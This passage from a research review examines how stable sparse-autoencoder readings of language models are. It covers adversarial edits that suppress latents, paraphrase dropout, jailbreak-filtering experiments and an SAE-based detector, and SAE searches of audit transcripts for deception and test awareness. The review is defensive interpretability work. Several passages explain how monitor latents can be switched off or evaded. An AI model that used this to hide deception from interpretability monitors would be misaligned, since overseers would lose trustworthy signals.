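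The untargeted attacks depend on the right-hand side because they treat a large change in latents after a small edit as a failure. Some of that change should happen. For example, deleting "Depot" from "Office Depot" should switch off a latent for retailers or office supplies.

Targeted attacks can move a text's meaning toward the target. In one example from the 2025 version, the original sentence was about Islamic architecture and the target sentence was about autonomous vehicles. The attack added "UAV AMC algorithms", and UAV usually stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone. The edited text therefore mentions something close to autonomous vehicles, so some of the increase in overlap correctly reflects what it says.

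Even an ordinary, non-adversarial edit that people would consider minor can switch off many SAE latents. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns and read the latents at the noun, reasoning that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Adding the adjective typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents.

### What someone reading the list would conclude

The stronger part of Li and colleagues' argument is that the broad topic survives the attack while most of the top latents change, so a person who relied on the list of latents would get a wrong impression of the text. Their summaries and probes are good evidence that the topic survives. After most of the edits, the model's summaries still gave the text's topic, and a simple classifier could still detect the broad concept in the hidden state.

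It makes little difference to someone relying on the list whether the hidden state moved a long way or the SAE exaggerated a small shift. Either way, the entries they would look at first no longer showed information that the model still had. How badly this misleads them depends on the labels, since a near-duplicate may replace a lost latent.

A change in meaning does not easily explain one of the Neuronpedia examples. The latent is active on words such as "was", "has" and "is", and the text was a long sentence about how lard and sunflower oil affect blood fats. Changing "the blood serum" to "rawDesc blood serum" switched the latent off at "was", a few words later. The hidden state at "was" must have changed, but the word itself had not, and nothing in the label suggests that the latent depends on an earlier "the".

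Li and colleagues want robustness to be a standard measure for evaluating tools that extract concepts from models, alongside reconstruction and label quality. They don't present their results as a case against SAEs. They expect transcoders and crosscoders, two related kinds of tool, to have the same weakness, because their training doesn't reward stable readings either.

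## Ordinary rewording, and SAEs put to use

Even without an adversary, a latent may stop activating when someone rewords a text, or fail to activate on a new text that closely resembles those used to label it.

### New texts like the old ones

Tian and colleagues tested how latents respond to new texts in Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new snippets that activated it.

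GPT-4.1-mini received the snippets but not the latent's label. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new snippets less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too broad. The test is therefore fairly lenient, since a latent only has to activate on text similar to its own examples, not on everything its label covers.

Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, all but 82 (about 6 per cent) were active on more than half of the new snippets. Twenty-three of those 82 were active on a fifth or fewer.

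A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check, annotators compared snippets with a latent's real examples without knowing where each snippet came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 new snippets that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the 24 snippets that did activate it. The samples were small, but the annotators judged only one of the 62 failures unrelated to the examples.

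The latents in this test were an easier group than average. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061. They dropped latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens of text, and latents that often failed to activate on their own examples when those were trimmed to ten tokens on either side of the active token. The second group depends on more distant context, so it may be especially sensitive to edits elsewhere in a text.

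Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 92 to 94 per cent in those with about 65,000 latents and 85 to 87 per cent in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs the researchers compared. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay off when a latent for algebra is on. Someone reading the full list of active latents would lose little, but a monitor based only on the mathematics latent would miss the text.

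### How a paraphrase pushes latents off the list

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase whole texts, and reviewers checked that the meaning had not changed. The researchers then averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each text and applied the SAE to that average, whereas Li and colleagues applied it at the last token.

The main finding, that latents near the cut-off are the ones that drop out, is clearest when the latents are sorted by how far their scores were above it. These are the results for a GPT-2 SAE with k = 128:

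| Distance above the cut-off | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 0.16 to 0.34 | 104 | 133 | 89.6% |
| 0.34 to 0.56 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.1 to 4.5 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| over 4.5 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

The groups are almost equal in size, so about half of a text's top 128 latents left the list when GPT-4o paraphrased the text. In Li and colleagues' control, replacing one word with a synonym removed about a third. A paraphrase changes far more words, and the two experiments used different models and SAEs, but half is a lot for a change that preserves the meaning.

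Some of these losses are less serious than they look. Huang and colleagues' SAEs set negative scores to zero even when they are among the top k, and when k is large, the lowest of the top k scores are often negative. The groups add up to almost exactly 128 latents per pair of texts, so they evidently include latents that were already off. The sensitivity figures exclude these latents and still fell as k rose.

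A larger k puts the latents near the cut-off closer together. The gap between the last latent on the list and the first one off it was below 0.01 for 10 per cent of texts at k = 32 and for 54 per cent at k = 128. When the gap is that small, a slight change in wording can swap the two, as in the toy TopK example. In one case, rewording "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers" moved a latent from 128th, the last place on the list, to 155th.

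Reconstruction improved as k rose over the same range. In the largest dictionary, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so a developer who chose k for accurate reconstruction would have got less stable readings.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with more active latents had higher average sensitivity. The two studies may disagree because they looked at different latents. The latents Huang and colleagues call rare are active on between one input in 200 and one in 20. In Tian and colleagues' million-latent SAE, about 107 latents are active at a time, so the average latent is active on roughly one token in 10,000. Huang and colleagues' averages exclude latents that rare, and they leave out nearly three quarters of the working latents in the k = 128 SAE.

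### A training change that keeps latents on the list

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. Their method adds a penalty to the SAE's usual training, using pairs of texts with the same meaning. It takes each latent that is active on the original text and compares its score on the paraphrase with those of the eight latents just below the cut-off there. If a is the latent's score on the paraphrase and B is a kind of average of the eight competitors' scores, the penalty is proportional to

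max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

The penalty is zero once the latent exceeds its competitors by 0.01, so it affects training only when the latent is at risk of dropping out.

On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 rose by 8.83 percentage points, from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent, and reconstruction hardly changed. Widening the gap at the cut-off for every text worked much worse. It quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less stable.

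The repair did little for other models. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 points on a small Qwen model, which was already at 93 per cent, and lowered it by 0.8 points on Gemma-2 9B, one of the models that Li and colleagues attacked.

Crowding at the cut-off could explain part of the attacks' success, because an attacker can search for the token that disturbs the most weakly active latents, whereas a paraphrase disturbs them by accident. But Li and colleagues' attacks left only 20 to 30 per cent of the original list. If their SAEs resembled the one in the table, an attack that removed the entire lower half of the list would also have to remove about half of the upper half to match that result, while paraphrasing removed only 18 per cent of the upper half.

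Huang and colleagues did not test adversarial edits. Running the same attack on SAEs with and without the repair would show how much of the damage comes from crowding.

### Latents for reasoning, or for the word "wait"

A few added tokens can also mislead a reader when the latent is stable but its label is wrong. Researchers often look for latents for a behaviour such as reasoning by comparing two sets of texts and keeping the latents that are much more active on one of them. But if the sets are worked solutions and ordinary web pages, they differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning, so a latent labelled "reasoning" may be responding to the vocabulary.

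Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the top 100 "reasoning" latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent (typically three) into short passages of web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became more active.

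Those percentages include small effects. A latent counted if its average activity rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several ways of inserting the tokens. With a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main experiments was 23 to 66 per cent.

For the latents that had not responded, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples, which were either non-reasoning texts that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. It succeeded often enough that none of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as tracking reasoning. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". However, Gemini had up to ten rounds for each latent, and it would help to know how latents with uncontroversial labels perform on the same test.

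Ma and colleagues offer a simplified model of why an SAE might prefer the phrase to the reasoning. Suppose the hidden state is

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction for a recurring word such as "wait", and g is the varied content of the reasoning, spread over n other directions. Each of those directions then carries only about b/√n. If the SAE's training charges λ per unit of latent strength, the best code sets every component below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 1, a = 1, b = 3 and n = 100, the word's component is 1 and survives. The content is three times as large in total, but its components are typically about 0.3, so most of them vanish.

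The model may still represent reasoning, and the SAE may still retain some trace of it. Ma and colleagues point out that the information could be spread over many latents. Their results are a reason not to name a single latent after a behaviour just because the two tend to occur together.

### High scores for partly random SAEs

The scores that researchers usually report for SAEs are poor predictors of these problems. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between a latent's interpretability score and its sensitivity.

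Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual scores even require an SAE to learn its directions properly. They gave the decoder random directions and let training adjust each one only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or more. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Score | Restricted | Fully trained |
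|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The SAEs were only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees and the encoder was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58.

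They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. None of the four scores in the table measures how readings change when a text is edited, so an SAE can do well on all four and still give unstable readings.

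### An SAE as a filter inside the model

SAEs can be useful without a stable list of latents. In the jailbreak experiments by Saiyed and colleagues, the SAE weakened the gradient-guided attack. It also cut the median success rate of a second attack, which searches without gradients, from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent.

The SAE's position in the model greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Attack strings made for the plain Gemma-2 9B succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time on that model, 0.9 per cent with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4 per cent with one at layer 35. The drawback of placing the SAE at layer 5 was that harmful requests succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time without any attack string.

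The benefit was also less clear for ready-made jailbreak prompts. With the SAE, the average success rate fell from 23.2 to 16.0 per cent according to one automatic grader, and from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent according to another. A simple check for refusal phrases showed no meaningful difference.

All these figures measure the model's behavior, not the stability of its readings, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues. In a separate analysis, Saiyed and colleagues measured the overlap in latents between two texts, dividing the number active on both by the number active on at least one. Attack strings made for different models had an average overlap of 0.36 with one another but only 0.09 with random text. The strings apparently produce a recognizable pattern of latents that a detector could look for.

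### Latents or raw hidden states?

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes such a detector for images, called SAEgis. It looks for subtle alterations that make a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describe something that isn't there. SAEgis finds the 256 latents that altered images activate most strongly compared with clean ones. It then counts how many of them a new image activates, and flags the image if the count is above a limit that only 2 per cent of clean images exceeded in calibration.

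The paper compares SAEgis with a simple detector that uses the model's hidden states directly, measuring whether an image is closer to the average clean image or the average altered one. Both combined several layers. The F1 score below is 100 only if a detector catches every altered image and raises no false alarms:

| Test images | SAE latents | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in calibration | 97.3 | 98.0 |
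| Different kind, such as medical scans instead of photographs | 94.4 | 82.2 |

On unfamiliar kinds of image, the raw detector still caught nearly every altered image, but almost 30 per cent of its alarms were false. So much of its disadvantage may come from a badly placed threshold, which better calibration might correct. The advantage of latents is also less certain for text. Korznikov and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which SAEs generalized poorly or did badly on practical tasks.

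SAEgis relies on many latents together, and its results became steady only with at least 128 of them. Mei and Ma's classifiers for harmful prompts similarly kept working although many individual latents changed. But the attacks on SAEgis were designed to change the model's description of an image, and none also tried to suppress the alarm latents. Li and colleagues' attacks show that an opponent with access to the SAE can suppress single latents in text. Whether one could suppress most of the 256 at once is an open question.

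### Searching transcripts in a model audit

SAE latents are already used to help check commercial models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used activations at the 99th percentile to choose training transcripts for closer study. *Section 4b*, another part of the summary, lists deception and awareness of being tested among the subjects of the search.

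This use can tolerate some instability. An investigator who reads a flagged transcript can see whether the label fits, so a false alarm wastes only time. Ordinary rewording is also least likely to remove strong activations, at least in GPT-2. The greater risk is a transcript that should have activated the latent but didn't, because nobody may ever read it.

In a June 2026 post on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers called studying transcripts with SAE latents "unwieldy", because every token has its own reading and even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They have tried averaging the hidden states over a whole turn of conversation. But averaging doesn't guarantee a stable reading. Huang and colleagues averaged over whole texts, and half of the top latents still changed under paraphrase, although their SAEs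 had learned to reconstruct single tokens rather than averages.
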